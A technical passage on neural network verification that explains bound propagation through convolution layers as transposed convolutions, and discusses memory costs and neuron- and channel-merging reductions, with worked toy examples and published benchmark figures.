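Substituting the edge filter turned the coefficients (0.5, 0, −1, 0) on $y$ into (0.5, 0, −1.5, 0, 1, 0) on $x$. Each coefficient on an output places a scaled copy of the kernel over that output's window, and overlapping copies add up:

$$\begin{aligned} 0.5 \text{ on } y_1: &\quad (0.5,\ 0,\ -0.5,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0) \\ -1 \text{ on } y_3: &\quad (0,\ 0,\ -1,\ 0,\ 1,\ 0). \end{aligned}$$

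This operation is a transposed convolution, and it is the same as multiplying by the transpose of the unrolled matrix. For an image with several channels, let $A_{k,i,j}$ be the coefficient on output $O_{k,i,j}$. In the notation of the convolution formula, the coefficient on input channel $l$ at row $u$ and column $v$ is

$$A'_{l,u,v} = \sum_{k,i,j} A_{k,i,j}\; K_{k,\,l,\;u+p-(i-1)s,\;v+p-(j-1)s}\,,$$

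where $K$ is 0 for positions outside the filter. The constant in the bound grows by $\sum_{k,i,j} A_{k,i,j}\,b_k$. Coefficients that would fall on the padding disappear, because the padding is always 0.

The pseudocode by Müller and colleagues sets an input's coefficient to zero each time another window reaches it. Implemented as written, it keeps only the last window's contribution, so $x_3$ would get a coefficient of −1 instead of −1.5. An implementation has to set all coefficients to zero once, before adding any window's contribution.

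Deep learning libraries already include transposed convolutions, because training uses them to pass gradients back through a convolution layer. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes a bound pass as carrying linear bounds backwards the way a gradient pass carries derivatives, in about the same time.

### How wide the field becomes

A neuron's coefficients never leave its receptive field. Müller and colleagues call the part of the field that lies in a given earlier layer a dependence set. If the set is $w$ positions wide, going back through a layer with kernel length $f$ and stride $s$ makes it

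$$w' = (w - 1)\,s + f$$

positions wide, starting from $w = 1$ for a single neuron. In the toy network, the width goes from 1 to 2 to 4, so $z_1$ depends on the first four pixels.

Take three 3 × 3 layers, one of which has a stride of 2. The width in the image depends on which one it is:

| Layer with stride 2 | Width before layer 3 | Before layer 2 | Before layer 1 (image) | Colour values in the field |
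|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 5 | 11 | 363 |
| Second | 3 | 7 | 9 | 243 |
| Third | 3 | 5 | 7 | 147 |

For the first row, the last step is (5 − 1) · 2 + 3 = 11. A stride spreads out the positions that all later layers use, so it widens the field most when it comes early. A stride in the third layer leaves the width at 7, the same as with no stride. Even the largest of these fields contains only about 12% of the colour values in a CIFAR-10 image.

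The fields of neighbouring neurons have the same shape and start a fixed distance apart, equal to the product of the strides. This distance is two pixels in all three cases. A program can therefore store each neuron's coefficients as a small dense block and calculate the block's location instead of listing the position of every nonzero entry.

The saving can be large. Suppose the earlier layer with 32 filters is followed by a second layer of the same kind, with the same height and width. Writing all 32,768 neurons of the second layer in terms of the first layer's outputs takes a matrix with about 1.07 billion entries, or 4.3 GB at four bytes each. But each neuron depends on only 3 × 3 × 32 = 288 outputs, so the blocks contain 9.4 million numbers and take up 38 MB. One more substitution leaves 75 coefficients per neuron, one for each of the three colours in 5 × 5 pixels. Storing both upper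 and lower bounds doubles the memory in either format. The ReLUs between the layers change the coefficients and the constant but add no new variables, unlike in a zonotope.

In a residual network, where shortcut connections let values skip layers, a neuron can depend on an earlier layer through two branches. Müller and colleagues substitute back through each branch separately and add the coefficients where the branches meet. The two blocks of coefficients may differ in size, so the program has to align them before adding them.

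### Local, but no longer shared

The savings so far come from local windows, so a locally connected layer would give blocks of the same size even though it does not share weights.

Weight sharing lets the verifier use the same kernel at every position and for every neuron whose bound it computes. In the two-layer example, the second layer's filters contain 9,216 weights. Without weight sharing, the verifier would need 9.4 million weights, as many as there are coefficients.

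The coefficients themselves usually stop being shared at the first ReLU. In the toy network, the second kernel is (1, 1) everywhere, but the upper lines of $r_1$ and $r_4$ have slope 0.5, and those of $r_2$ and $r_3$ have slope 1. The upper bounds on the outputs are therefore:

| Output | Upper bound | Coefficients on its four pixels |
|---|---|---|
| $z_1$ | $0.5y_1 + y_2 + 0.1$ | (0.5, 1, −0.5, −1) |
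| $z_2$ | $y_2 + y_3$ | (1, 1, −1, −1) |
| $z_3$ | $y_3 + 0.5y_4 + 0.1$ | (1, 0.5, −1, −0.5) |

If all four ReLUs were always active, every row would be (1, 1, −1, −1) and the verifier could store it once.

*CNN-Cert* (Boopathy, Weng and colleagues, 2018) gives the general rule. For an upper bound, the rule multiplies each positive filter weight by the slope of the ReLU's upper linear bound at that position, and each negative weight by the slope of the lower one. The result is a locally connected layer, because its weights vary with position, although the paper calls it a convolution. The next substitution combines these weights with the shared kernel of the preceding layer.

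### Why one backward pass is not enough

The lines that bound a ReLU depend on the range of its input, so a verifier has to bound the hidden neurons before it can bound the outputs. It runs a backward pass from each hidden neuron, treating that neuron as the output of a shorter network. A classifier with ten classes needs only nine final expressions, one for each incorrect class, but the second layer in the example above has 32,768 neurons. Müller and colleagues therefore say this takes much more computation than an ordinary gradient, which is usually computed only from the last layer. The tutorial's comparison with gradients applies to a single backward pass.

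With full matrices, $L$ layers of $N$ neurons take on the order of $L^2 N^3$ operations. Each substitution multiplies an $N \times N$ matrix of coefficients by an $N \times N$ matrix of weights, and there are up to $L$ substitutions from each of $L$ layers. For images of $r \times r$ pixels and layers with $n$ filters of size $k \times k$, $N$ is $r^2 n$. Boopathy and colleagues compare the two costs for a stride of 1:

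$$\text{full matrices: } r^6 L^2 n^3, \qquad \text{CNN-Cert: } r^2 L^6 k^4 n^3 .$$

The ratio of the first to the second is $(r/(Lk))^4$. Since $Lk$ is roughly the width of the receptive field in the image, the advantage shrinks quickly as the field approaches the size of the image. Their formula somewhat overestimates the computation needed, because counting only the products that a transposed convolution needs gives $L^4$ instead of $L^6$.

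A verifier can skip many backward passes, because once a neuron's range shows that its ReLU is stable, a tighter range would not improve the result. GPUPoly, the verifier by Müller and colleagues, computes interval ranges first and starts backward passes only from neurons that might be unstable. It also drops a neuron during the pass as soon as a candidate bound shows that its sign cannot change. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) describes a tool that similarly begins with intervals and runs backward passes only from nodes with unstable neurons.

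The faster variant CROWN-IBP skips the intermediate passes and computes the ranges of hidden neurons with interval arithmetic. On ConvSuper, an MNIST network with 88,000 neurons and ordinary training, it took 0.3 milliseconds per image but proved none of 9,901 images robust at a radius of 8/255. GPUPoly took 266 milliseconds per image and proved 8,885 robust. On a network trained to be verifiable with CROWN-IBP, CROWN-IBP proved 9,332 images robust and GPUPoly proved 9,338. The intermediate passes therefore matter most for networks that were not trained to be verifiable.

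### Measured savings

Boopathy and colleagues compared CNN-Cert with Fast-Lin, a backward verifier for fully connected networks, on ten images per network. Fast-Lin worked on the unrolled networks. Because most of the matrix is zero, they also wrote a version of Fast-Lin with sparse matrices. The average times per image, when every pixel may change independently, were:

| Network | Hidden neurons | CNN-Cert, seconds | Fast-Lin, seconds | Speed-up | Speed-up over sparse Fast-Lin |
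|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 layers, 5 filters | 8,680 | 2.3 | 9.0 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| MNIST, 4 layers, 20 filters | 34,720 | 17.3 | 173.4 | 10.0 | 2.0 |
| MNIST, 5 layers, 5 filters | 10,680 | 5.0 | 16.9 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers, 10 filters | 29,360 | 20.9 | 169.3 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers, 5 filters | 19,100 | 15.1 | 78.0 | 5.2 | 1.5 |

In most rows, skipping the zeros gives most of the speedup, and storing the bounds as convolutions adds a factor of at most 2. When the change to the image was measured in other ways, that factor reached 5.2 on the smallest network. The convolution format does not reduce precision, since CNN-Cert certifies the same radii as CROWN when both use the same lines around the ReLUs. CNN-Cert's radii were 14% to 23% larger than Fast-Lin's in these tests because it chooses better lower slopes.

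These times are now mainly of historical interest. CNN-Cert ran in Python on an ordinary processor, and a seven-layer Tiny ImageNet network took about an hour and a half per image. Two years later, GPUPoly moved the computation to a graphics processor, where small dense blocks are much more efficient than lists of nonzero entries. Müller and colleagues compared it with DeepPoly on an ordinary processor, which used such lists. Both tools proved the same number of images:

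| Network | Neurons | Radius | DeepPoly | GPUPoly | Proved, of correctly classified images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ConvBig | 48,000 | 0.3 | 12 s | 0.54 ms | 441 of 487 |
| MNIST, ConvSuper | 88,000 | 8/255 | 271 s | 266 ms | 428 of 495 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvBig | 62,000 | 8/255 | 38 s | 0.73 ms | 127 of 226 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvLarge | 230,000 | 8/255 | 309 s | 4.5 ms | 138 of 232 |

The text of the paper gives a speed-up of up to 250 times for networks with ordinary training, but the times for ConvSuper imply about 1,000. The times for ConvLarge imply 68,000. It is impossible to tell how much of the speed-up comes from local storage, because GPUPoly also uses different hardware and stops early at stable neurons.

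Early stopping has a large effect on running time. Müller and colleagues tested two versions of ResNet18, a residual network with 558,000 neurons. Verifying the version trained against attacks took 397 seconds per image at a radius of 1/500. Verifying the version trained with DiffAI, a method that aims at provable robustness, took 17 milliseconds at the much larger radius of 8/255. But the DiffAI version classified only 372 of 1,000 images correctly, compared with 823 for the other. The three networks in the table with times of a few milliseconds or less were also trained with DiffAI.

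Müller and colleagues report that standard matrix methods on graphics processors ran out of memory at around 170,000 neurons, while GPUPoly handled a residual network with 967,000 on a 16 GB card. It did so even though it stores each coefficient as an interval to cover rounding errors, which doubles the memory needed. If the coefficients do not all fit, GPUPoly processes them in groups. Its bounds account for any order of additions in the deployed network, but may not hold if the network computes convolutions with Winograd's method.

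### Patches in current tools

auto_LiRPA now has local storage too. According to the *auto_LiRPA* project's README, it gained a memory-efficient implementation of backward bounds for convolution layers in October 2020. The library does the core bound computations for α,β-CROWN, which has won the annual verification competition. The current interface documentation by MathWorks lists two formats for α,β-CROWN's convolutions. The default, "patches", is efficient but does not support every architecture. The alternative, "matrix", is slower and supports more.

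A patch, like GPUPoly's dense block, holds one neuron's coefficients over its window. Published measurements of what patches save on their own are hard to find. An older version of the README refers users to a script that compares the two formats, so they can measure the difference on a particular network.

In α-CROWN, the optimised slopes also take up memory, because each hidden neuron whose bound the verifier computes can have its own set of slopes for the ReLUs below it. An option in auto_LiRPA lets all neurons of a layer use the same set, which saves memory but loosens the bounds slightly. Unlike a convolution's shared filter weights, the slopes in this set still differ between positions, so the coefficients still vary across the image.

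### When the field covers the image

The benefit of small blocks shrinks with depth because receptive fields grow. Sixteen layers of 3 × 3 filters with a stride of 1 give a field 33 pixels across, wider than a CIFAR-10 image. In VGG16, the field is 40 × 40 pixels in the last convolution layer of the third block, or about 3% of the 224 × 224 image. In the network's last convolution layer, it is 196 × 196 pixels, or 77% of the image. Storing the pixel coefficients of that layer's 100,352 neurons would take about 46 GB as blocks and 60 GB as a full matrix, for the upper bounds alone.

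A fully connected layer removes the locality in one step. Image classifiers often end with such layers, so the final comparison between two class scores usually reaches the last convolution layer with coefficients on all of its outputs. The comparison itself still needs little memory because there are only a few class scores. Nine expressions over 100,352 values take less than 4 MB.

Even when the coefficients cover the whole image, substitution through a convolution takes less computation than through a fully connected layer. With a 3 × 3 filter, each output's coefficient contributes to only nine positions per input channel, however large the image is. The main difficulty is then the number of neurons that need their own pass. If 1% of the neurons in VGG16's last convolution layer were unstable, their blocks would take up about 0.5 GB, compared with 46 GB for the whole layer.

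## What neuron merging does to shared weights

In all the methods so far, most of the computation is on individual neurons, because an unstable ReLU adds a generator, a split or a backward pass. Network reduction avoids some of this work by building a smaller network such that verifying it also verifies the original. It usually does this by neuron merging, which replaces several neurons with one neuron or a constant and adds an error term to cover the difference. In a convolution layer, merging can break the weight sharing.

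### The merging rule and its proof

Ladner and Althoff merge neurons whose values stay close to each other for every input in $\mathcal{X}$. Let $W_1$ and $b_1$ be the weights and biases before the activation function, and $W_2$ and $b_2$ those after it. Let $B$ be the set of neurons to merge and $R$ the set of remaining neurons, and let the box $\mathcal{I}_B$ contain every value that the neurons in $B$ can take. The reduced network has

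$$\begin{aligned} \hat W_1 &= W_1[R,\cdot], & \hat b_1 &= b_1[R], \\ \hat W_2 &= W_2[\cdot,R], & \hat b_2 &= b_2 + W_2[\cdot,B]\;\mathcal{I}_B . \end{aligned}$$

The rule deletes the merged neurons' rows before the activation and their columns after it. Their contribution to the next layer becomes an interval bias, a bias given as a range. If neuron $i$ has the range $[l_i, u_i]$ and the weight $w_{ji}$ on output $j$, the bias of output $j$ grows by

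$$\Big[\sum_{i \in B} \min(w_{ji} l_i,\, w_{ji} u_i),\;\; \sum_{i \in B} \max(w_{ji} l_i,\, w_{ji} u_i)\Big].$$

Ladner and Althoff describe the merged neurons as a single neuron with a constant output. A constant times a weight is a bias, so this neuron is removed too.

To see that the rule is sound, take any input from $\mathcal{X}$ and let $h$ hold the original network's values after the activation. The activation function acts on each neuron separately, so deleting some rows of $W_1$ does not change the values of the other neurons. The original next layer computes

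$$W_2 h + b_2 = W_2[\cdot,R]\,h_R + W_2[\cdot,B]\,h_B + b_2 .$$

Since $h_B$ lies in $\mathcal{I}_B$, some choice of biases within the interval biases gives exactly this result in the reduced network. All later layers are the same in both networks, so with that choice the reduced network also produces the original output. A sound verifier must cover every choice within the interval biases. If it proves that none of them leads to an unsafe output, the original network cannot produce one either.

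The argument works for any activation function that acts on each neuron separately. It also allows repeated mergers, because ranges computed on a soundly reduced network still contain the original network's values. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) uses the same kind of merger and proves its soundness by contradiction. If the original network had a counterexample that the reduced network lacked, some merged neuron would have to take a value outside its computed range.

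In the toy network, $r_2$ and $r_3$ both have the range [0.4, 0.8]. Merging them removes the middle two columns of the second layer's unrolled matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat b_2 = \begin{pmatrix} [0.4,\ 0.8] \\ [0.8,\ 1.6] \\ [0.4,\ 0.8] \end{pmatrix}.$$

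The reduced network therefore computes $z_1$ as $r_1$ plus a number between 0.4 and 0.8, and $z_2$ as a number between 0.8 and 1.6 that no longer depends on the image.

### Sound, but no longer a convolution

In the reduced layer, weights and biases vary with position, so the layer is no longer a convolution. The kernel (1, 0, 0, 1) with a padding of three and a stride of two would produce these three rows, but a convolution cannot have two different biases in one channel. The reduction is still sound because the proof does not require the rows of $W_2$ to share their weights.

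Losing the structure mainly increases storage. If the earlier layer with 32 filters is followed by a second one of the same kind, the second layer's filters contain 9,216 weights. After a merger removes nine tenths of the 32,768 neurons between the two layers, the second layer's matrix still has about 107 million entries, or 0.43 GB at four bytes each. Only about 0.9 million are nonzero, but that is still about a hundred times the number of filter weights. The layer also needs 32,768 interval biases instead of 32 biases. A later merger can also remove most of the matrix's rows.

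A program can avoid the irregular matrix by keeping the grid at its full size and setting the merged neurons to zero. Convolving this grid with the original kernel gives the same result as deleting the columns. Two more convolutions give the interval biases by applying the earlier rule for boxes to the midpoints and radii of the merged neurons' ranges. In the toy network, the midpoints (0, 0.6, 0.6, 0) give (0.6, 1.2, 0.6) and the radii (0, 0.2, 0.2, 0) give (0.2, 0.4, 0.2), which are the midpoints and radii of the intervals above. This method avoids the ReLU work on the merged neurons but still needs memory for a full-size grid. Ladner and Althoff write the convolution as a sparse matrix and shorten the vectors instead.

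The merger also costs precision, and here it costs the proof. A zonotope verifier with DeepZ's relaxation puts $r_1$ in [−0.1, 0.2], so

$$z_1 - z_2 \in [-0.1,\ 0.2] + [0.4,\ 0.8] - [0.8,\ 1.6] = [-1.3,\ 0.2].$$

Without the merger, the same verifier found [−0.9, −0.2]. The merger widens the range because the two interval biases vary independently, so $r_2$ no longer cancels. Giving each merged neuron its own generator, (0.2, 0.2, 0) for $r_2$ and (0, 0.2, 0.2) for $r_3$, would restore the upper bound of −0.2. But the merged neurons would then add at least as many generators as before the merger, and here more, because $r_2$ and $r_3$ are stable and needed none of their own.

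Local windows limit how much precision each output loses. If every merged neuron stays within $\delta$ of some constant, the interval bias of output $j$ has a radius of at most $\delta \sum_{i \in B} |w_{ji}|$. In a convolution layer, this sum covers only the merged neurons in the output's window, so it never exceeds the sum of the filter's absolute weights, however many neurons are merged elsewhere. In a fully connected layer, it covers every merged neuron.

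### An unsound shortcut

Writing the merger into the shared kernel keeps the convolution, but a change that suits one position also affects all the others. For example, in $z_2 = r_2 + r_3$, the two neurons differ by at most 0.4, so $2r_3$ plus an error between −0.4 and 0.4 is a sound replacement for $z_2$. At this position, the replacement is equivalent to using a kernel of (0, 2) with an interval bias of [−0.4, 0.4].

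If a program uses this kernel and bias for the whole layer, $z_3$ becomes $2r_4$ plus the same error. Since $r_4$ is at most 0.2, the verifier would wrongly report that $z_3$ never exceeds 0.8. The permitted image (0.8, 0.8, 0.9, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1) has $r_3 = 0.8$ and $r_4 = 0.2$, so its true $z_3$ is 1.0.

Editing the kernel is sound if the bias covers the error at every position. Here the error for $z_1$ is $r_1 - r_2$, which lies in [−0.8, −0.2], and the error for $z_3$ is $r_3 - r_4$, which lies in [0.2, 0.8]. A single shared bias would have to be [−0.8, 0.8], twice as wide as the bias needed for $z_2$ alone. This makes the bounds nearly useless for scores that are normally 0.6 and 1.2.

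### Merging by weights

Some reductions compare the neurons' incoming weights instead of their values. Neighbouring neurons in a convolution layer use the same kernel, so they might seem ideal candidates. But their rows in the unrolled matrix are one step apart:

$$r_2: (0, 1, 0, -1, 0, 0), \qquad r_3: (0, 0, 1, 0, -1, 0).$$

A rule that compares the rows entry by entry sees two neurons that have no input in common.

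In *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019) reduce a network so that its single output never falls below that of the original, so any upper bound on the reduced network's output also holds for the original's. Before merging neurons, they sort them into classes. A neuron is "pos" if all its outgoing weights are positive and "neg" if they are all negative. It is "inc" if raising its value raises the network's output and "dec" if doing so lowers the output. They split a neuron that fits no class into up to four copies, each with some of its outgoing connections.

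Two neurons of the same class can then merge. The new neuron's outgoing weights are the sums of the old ones. For each input, its incoming weight is the larger of the two old weights if the neurons are inc, and the smaller if they are dec. The new neuron's value is therefore no lower than either old value for inc neurons, and no higher than either for dec neurons. In both cases, the output stays the same or increases.

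To apply this to the toy property, add an output that computes $z_1 - z_2$. Raising $z_1$ raises this output and raising $z_2$ lowers it. Since $r_2$ feeds both, it needs two copies. The copy that feeds $z_2$ belongs to the same class as $r_3$, pos and dec, so the two can merge. Taking the smaller weight for every pixel gives

$$(0,\ 0,\ 0,\ -1,\ -1,\ 0).$$

The pixels are never negative, so the merged neuron is always 0, and so is $z_2$ in the reduced network. The rule has removed the positive weights that detect the bright side of the edge, so the result, though sound, gives very little information.

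The rule needs non-negative inputs, as Elboher and colleagues point out in an example. ReLU outputs are never negative, but image pixels may be, because many programs subtract the average brightness first. If one neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, another computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, and the output adds them, the merged network computes $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. At $x = -1$ the merged network outputs 0, but the original outputs 1. Shifting the pixels to start at 0 and adjusting the biases avoids the problem.

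Elboher and colleagues choose pairs of neurons to merge by taking the largest difference between the two neurons' weights on any one input and preferring pairs for which it is small. In the toy network, this difference is 1 both for $r_2$ and $r_3$ and for $r_1$ and $r_2$. The measure therefore ranks the two pairs equally, even though on the unperturbed image $r_2$ and $r_3$ both equal 0.6, while $r_1$ equals 0.

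The tests used ACAS Xu, a set of fully connected networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, with 300 hidden neurons each. Splitting the neurons into classes can initially increase their number to 1,200. If verification finds a counterexample for the reduced network that does not hold for the original, the method splits a merged neuron and repeats the verification. In the runs that started from the smallest possible network and finished, the final network averaged 268.8 neurons, compared with 310 in the original, including inputs and outputs.

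Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal (2020), in *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks*, also merge by weights but keep both ends of the range. The merged neuron's incoming weight from each input is an interval that contains all the old weights. Its outgoing weight to a neuron is the interval from the smallest to the largest old weight, multiplied by the number $n$ of merged neurons. Without this factor, the reduced network can miss the true output. For example, if two hidden neurons each copy the input and the output adds them, an input of 1 gives 2, but the reduced network without the factor has an outgoing weight of 1 and outputs only 1.

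The proof uses the average $\bar v$ of the merged neurons' values $v_i$. If these values are non-negative and not all zero, then

$$\sum_i w_i v_i = w\,\bar v \quad\text{with}\quad w = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\bar v}, \qquad n \min_i w_i \le w \le n \max_i w_i .$$

A single neuron with the average value and some permitted weight contributes the same amount as the group it replaces. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal state this step for all real numbers, but it fails for values of 1 and −1, whose average is 0. Their theorem is unaffected because it applies only to merging ReLU neurons, not inputs. Other activation functions need a separate argument, and *Abstract Neural Networks* (2020) notes that their result covers only ReLU and intervals.

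Merging $r_2$ and $r_3$ gives a neuron with weights in [0, 1] on $x_2$ and $x_3$ and in [−1, 0] on $x_4$ and $x_5$. Its value can range from 0 to 1.8, although the original neurons stay between 0.4 and 0.8. Its weight to $z_2$ is exactly 2, and its weights to $z_1$ and $z_3$ lie in [0, 2].

Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal grouped the neurons of ACAS Xu networks at random. In their smallest reductions, the upper bound on the output varied by a factor of two depending on the grouping. The solver did not finish on the unreduced network, so even a loose bound was an improvement. But interval weights can multiply through the layers. Ladner and Althoff report that INNAbstract, a later method of this kind, reduces ACAS Xu networks to ten neurons but produces output sets with radii up to $10^{17}$.

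### Merging by values on sample images

*DeepAbstract* (Ashok, Hashemi and colleagues, 2020) compares neurons by their values on a finite set of sample inputs. It groups neurons whose values are similar across the samples using k-means clustering, a standard method for forming compact groups. One neuron in each group, the representative, keeps its incoming weights and receives the sum of the group's outgoing weights.

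If the unperturbed toy image is the only sample, $r_2$ and $r_3$ have identical records. With $r_2$ as the representative, the scores become

$$z_1 = r_1 + r_2, \qquad z_2 = 2r_2, \qquad z_3 = r_2 + r_4 .$$

This is exact for the sample but not for its neighbours. In the reduced network, $z_3$ never exceeds 0.8, because a bright $x_4$ raises $r_4$ but lowers $r_2$. In the original network, $z_3$ reaches 1.0 on the image used above.

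The similarity also depends on the image. If we add a second sample, (0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2), with the edge one pixel further to the right, the record of $r_2$ becomes (0.6, 0) and that of $r_3$ becomes (0.6, 0.6), so the two are no longer similar. Neighbouring neurons in a convolutional network often have similar values on one image because the image is smooth around them, but this similarity may disappear when the samples include many different images.

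The four ways of merging $r_2$ and $r_3$ have the following effects on the toy property:

| What replaces $r_2$ and $r_3$ | Range of $z_1 - z_2$ | Inputs for which the merger is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (exact result) | [−0.8, −0.2] | – |
| Interval biases | [−1.3, 0.2] | The permitted images |
| Smallest weights | At most 1.0 | All images without negative pixels |
| Interval weights | [−3.6, 0.2] | All images |
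| A representative, without an error term | [−0.8, −0.2] | Only the sample itself |

Only the last merger seems to prove the property, but it is not sound on the permitted images. Merging by weights keeps the reduced network valid for other images, but it gives much wider bounds in this example.

When Ashok and colleagues transfer a proof to the original network, they widen the bounds at each layer by the distance between each neuron and its representative. As printed, their theorem uses distances measured only on the samples but applies them to perturbed inputs. Suppose that two neurons compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1)$, the output adds them, and the only sample is $x = 1$. Both neurons equal 1 there, so their distance is 0 and the bounds are not widened. For $x$ between 0.5 and 1.5, replacing both neurons with the first gives an output range of [1, 3], but the original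 output ranges from 0.5 to 3.5. The transfer is sound only if the distances hold for all permitted inputs.

Their experiments show how much the error term limits the transfer of proofs from the reduced network to the original. On a fully connected MNIST network with six layers of 300 neurons, DeepPoly proved 197 of 200 images robust in 48 minutes. With 14.7% of the neurons removed, they could transfer the proofs for 195 images, and the whole process took 36 minutes. With 18.1% removed, they could transfer the proofs for only 63 images. With 19.4% removed, DeepPoly still proved 196 images robust on the reduced network, but none of the proofs transferred. When they required only that accuracy drop by at most one percentage point, they could remove 61.7% of the neurons from a network with 1,000 per layer. They left convolutional networks to future work.

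### Merging whole channels

A merger keeps the convolution structure if it treats all positions alike, which means merging whole channels. Let $R_p$ and $R_q$ be two channels after the ReLU, and let $K_{k,p}$ and $K_{k,q}$ be the slices of the next layer's filter $k$ that act on them. Their combined contribution to output channel $k$ is

$$K_{k,p} * R_p + K_{k,q} * R_q = (K_{k,p} + K_{k,q}) * R_p + K_{k,q} * (R_q - R_p).$$

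Merging deletes the filter that produces $R_q$ and adds the two slices together. If the channels differ by at most $e$ at every position for every permitted image, the last term lies between $-e\,\|K_{k,q}\|_1$ and $e\,\|K_{k,q}\|_1$, where $\|K_{k,q}\|_1$ is the sum of the slice's absolute weights. One interval bias per output channel therefore covers this error at every position, including the edges, where padding only removes terms from the sum.

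To find $e$, let $F_p$ and $F_q$ be the filters that produce the two channels, and $b_p$ and $b_q$ their biases. A ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers, so it is enough to bound

$$(F_q - F_p) * x + b_q - b_p .$$

A verifier can do this with one interval convolution, using the difference of the filters, and then take the largest absolute value over all positions.

Give the toy network a second channel with kernel (1, 0, −0.9), and let the next layer apply the slice (1, 1) to the first channel and (0.5, 0.5) to the second. The difference of the kernels is (0, 0, 0.1) and no pixel exceeds 0.9, so $e = 0.09$. The merged layer has the kernel (1.5, 1.5) and the interval bias [−0.09, 0.09]. Since $r_1 - r_3$ is at most −0.2,

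$$z_1 - z_2 \le 1.5 \cdot (-0.2) + 0.18 = -0.12 .$$

This proves the property, and both layers are still convolutions. The exact upper bound is −0.28.

The two kernels in this example were almost equal by design. In a layer whose filters each have 288 weights, a difference of 0.01 in every weight could add up to 2.88 for inputs between 0 and 1. The difference may be much smaller over the input set, but $e$ still has to cover the position where the channels differ most. A compromise is to share the weights and let the interval bias vary with position. Replacing a channel with a constant would work only if the channel is nearly the same across the whole image. The single channel of the original toy network ranges from 0 to 0.8, so a constant would put every score in [0, 1.6].

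The class-based rule of Elboher and colleagues can also keep the structure if we apply it to channels. Splitting a filter slice into its positive and negative weights gives two filter slices, and taking the larger or smaller of two filters' weights gives one new filter that applies at all positions. In the two-channel example, we raise $z_1$ by taking the larger weights, (1, 0, −0.9), and lower $z_2$ by taking the smaller ones, (1, 0, −1). The upper bound on $z_1 - z_2$ is then −0.15, slightly better than with the interval bias. The rule works much better here than on $r_2$ and $r_3$ because the two filters have their nonzero weights in the same places.

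### Channel merging in network compression

Compression methods already merge channels to save memory and computation. The result is still an ordinary convolutional network that existing software can run. But most of these methods are designed for high accuracy on test images, which gives a verifier no bound for the inputs between those images.

*Neuron Merging* (2020) compensates for neurons removed by pruning, without needing training data. The paper evaluates the method on particular images, comparing accuracy before any retraining and measuring how well the smaller network reproduces the original's intermediate outputs.

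Under strict conditions on the weights, merging neurons leaves the network's output unchanged. In *Compressing neural networks via formal methods*, Ressi, Romanello and colleagues (2024) prove this for fully connected layers. They treat the nodes as states of a random process and adapt lumpability, a criterion for combining such states without changing the process's overall behaviour. In a convolution layer, a simple example is a filter with exactly twice the weights and bias of another. Its channel after the ReLU is twice the other filter's channel, so the two can be merged without an error term by adjusting the next layer's weights. Trained weights rarely meet such conditions exactly, so Ressi and colleagues also use MNIST to test a relaxed version of the method, which only approximates the original network.

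*TropNNC* (Fotopoulos, Maragos and Misiakos, 2026) compresses both fully connected and convolution layers and proves an error bound. For a network with several outputs, its basic algorithm groups neurons with similar incoming and outgoing weights, then gives each group the average of the incoming weights and the sum of the outgoing ones. For a single output, the algorithm scales each neuron's incoming weights and bias by the absolute value of its outgoing weight and adds up the scaled vectors in each group. Neurons with positive outgoing weights are grouped separately from those with negative ones.

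Their bound for the second case concerns one hidden ReLU layer. Let neuron $i$ have incoming weights $a_i$, bias $b_i$ and outgoing weight $c_i$, and let $\delta_{\max}$ be the largest distance between a scaled vector $c_i(a_i, b_i)$ and the centre of its group, with distances measured on the scaled vectors. Then for all inputs $x$ of length at most $r$, the outputs $v$ and $\tilde v$ of the two networks satisfy

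$$|v(x) - \tilde v(x)| \le \sqrt{r^2 + 1}\; \sum_i \min\{\|c_i (a_i, b_i)\|,\ \delta_{\max}\}.$$

For CIFAR-10 images with values between 0 and 1, $r$ would have to be about 55 to cover every possible image. The bound can also be loose when neighbouring positions are merged. To merge $r_2$ and $r_3$ for the output $z_2$, the algorithm adds their rows and obtains $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 + x_3 - x_4 - x_5)$. This equals $r_2 + r_3$ for every permitted image, because the inputs to both ReLUs are never negative. The bound still allows an error of about 3.8, since it depends only on the weights and the length of the input.

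One can also compress the network first and bound the error afterwards. Mo and Xiang (2024), in *Maximum output discrepancy computation for convolutional neural network compression*, run the original and the compressed network side by side on the same ImageStar. Their "merged network" joins these two networks and does not merge neurons. Each generator contains one image for each network, and both images are scaled by the same factor, so the calculation tracks how the two networks' values vary together. A final layer subtracts the outputs. The method requires both networks to have the same number and types of layers. Merging channels preserves both. If one network has fewer layers, Mo and Xiang add layers that pass their input on unchanged.

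For the toy network with $r_2$ as the representative, this calculation would show that $z_3$ differs from its original value by $r_3 - r_2$, which lies in [−0.4, 0.4]. Adding 0.4 to the reduced network's upper limit of 0.8 gives a sound upper limit of 1.2 for the original. For a classifier whose scores can each change by at most $d$, a lead of more than $2d$ in the reduced network proves that the original chooses the same class.

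Mo and Xiang apply their method to a quantised version of VGG16. The method suits someone who wants to deploy the compressed network and needs a guarantee about it. It does little to speed up verification of the original network, because bounding the difference between the two already requires propagating the input set through the original.

A verifier that merged channels would need to bound the error without that extra pass, as in the two-channel example. None of the compression methods above provides such a bound for a deep convolutional network as part of a verifier. Ladner and Althoff believed their method was the first sound reduction to consider convolutional networks explicitly. It merges neurons by their values at individual positions.

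## Merging neighbouring pixels for one input set

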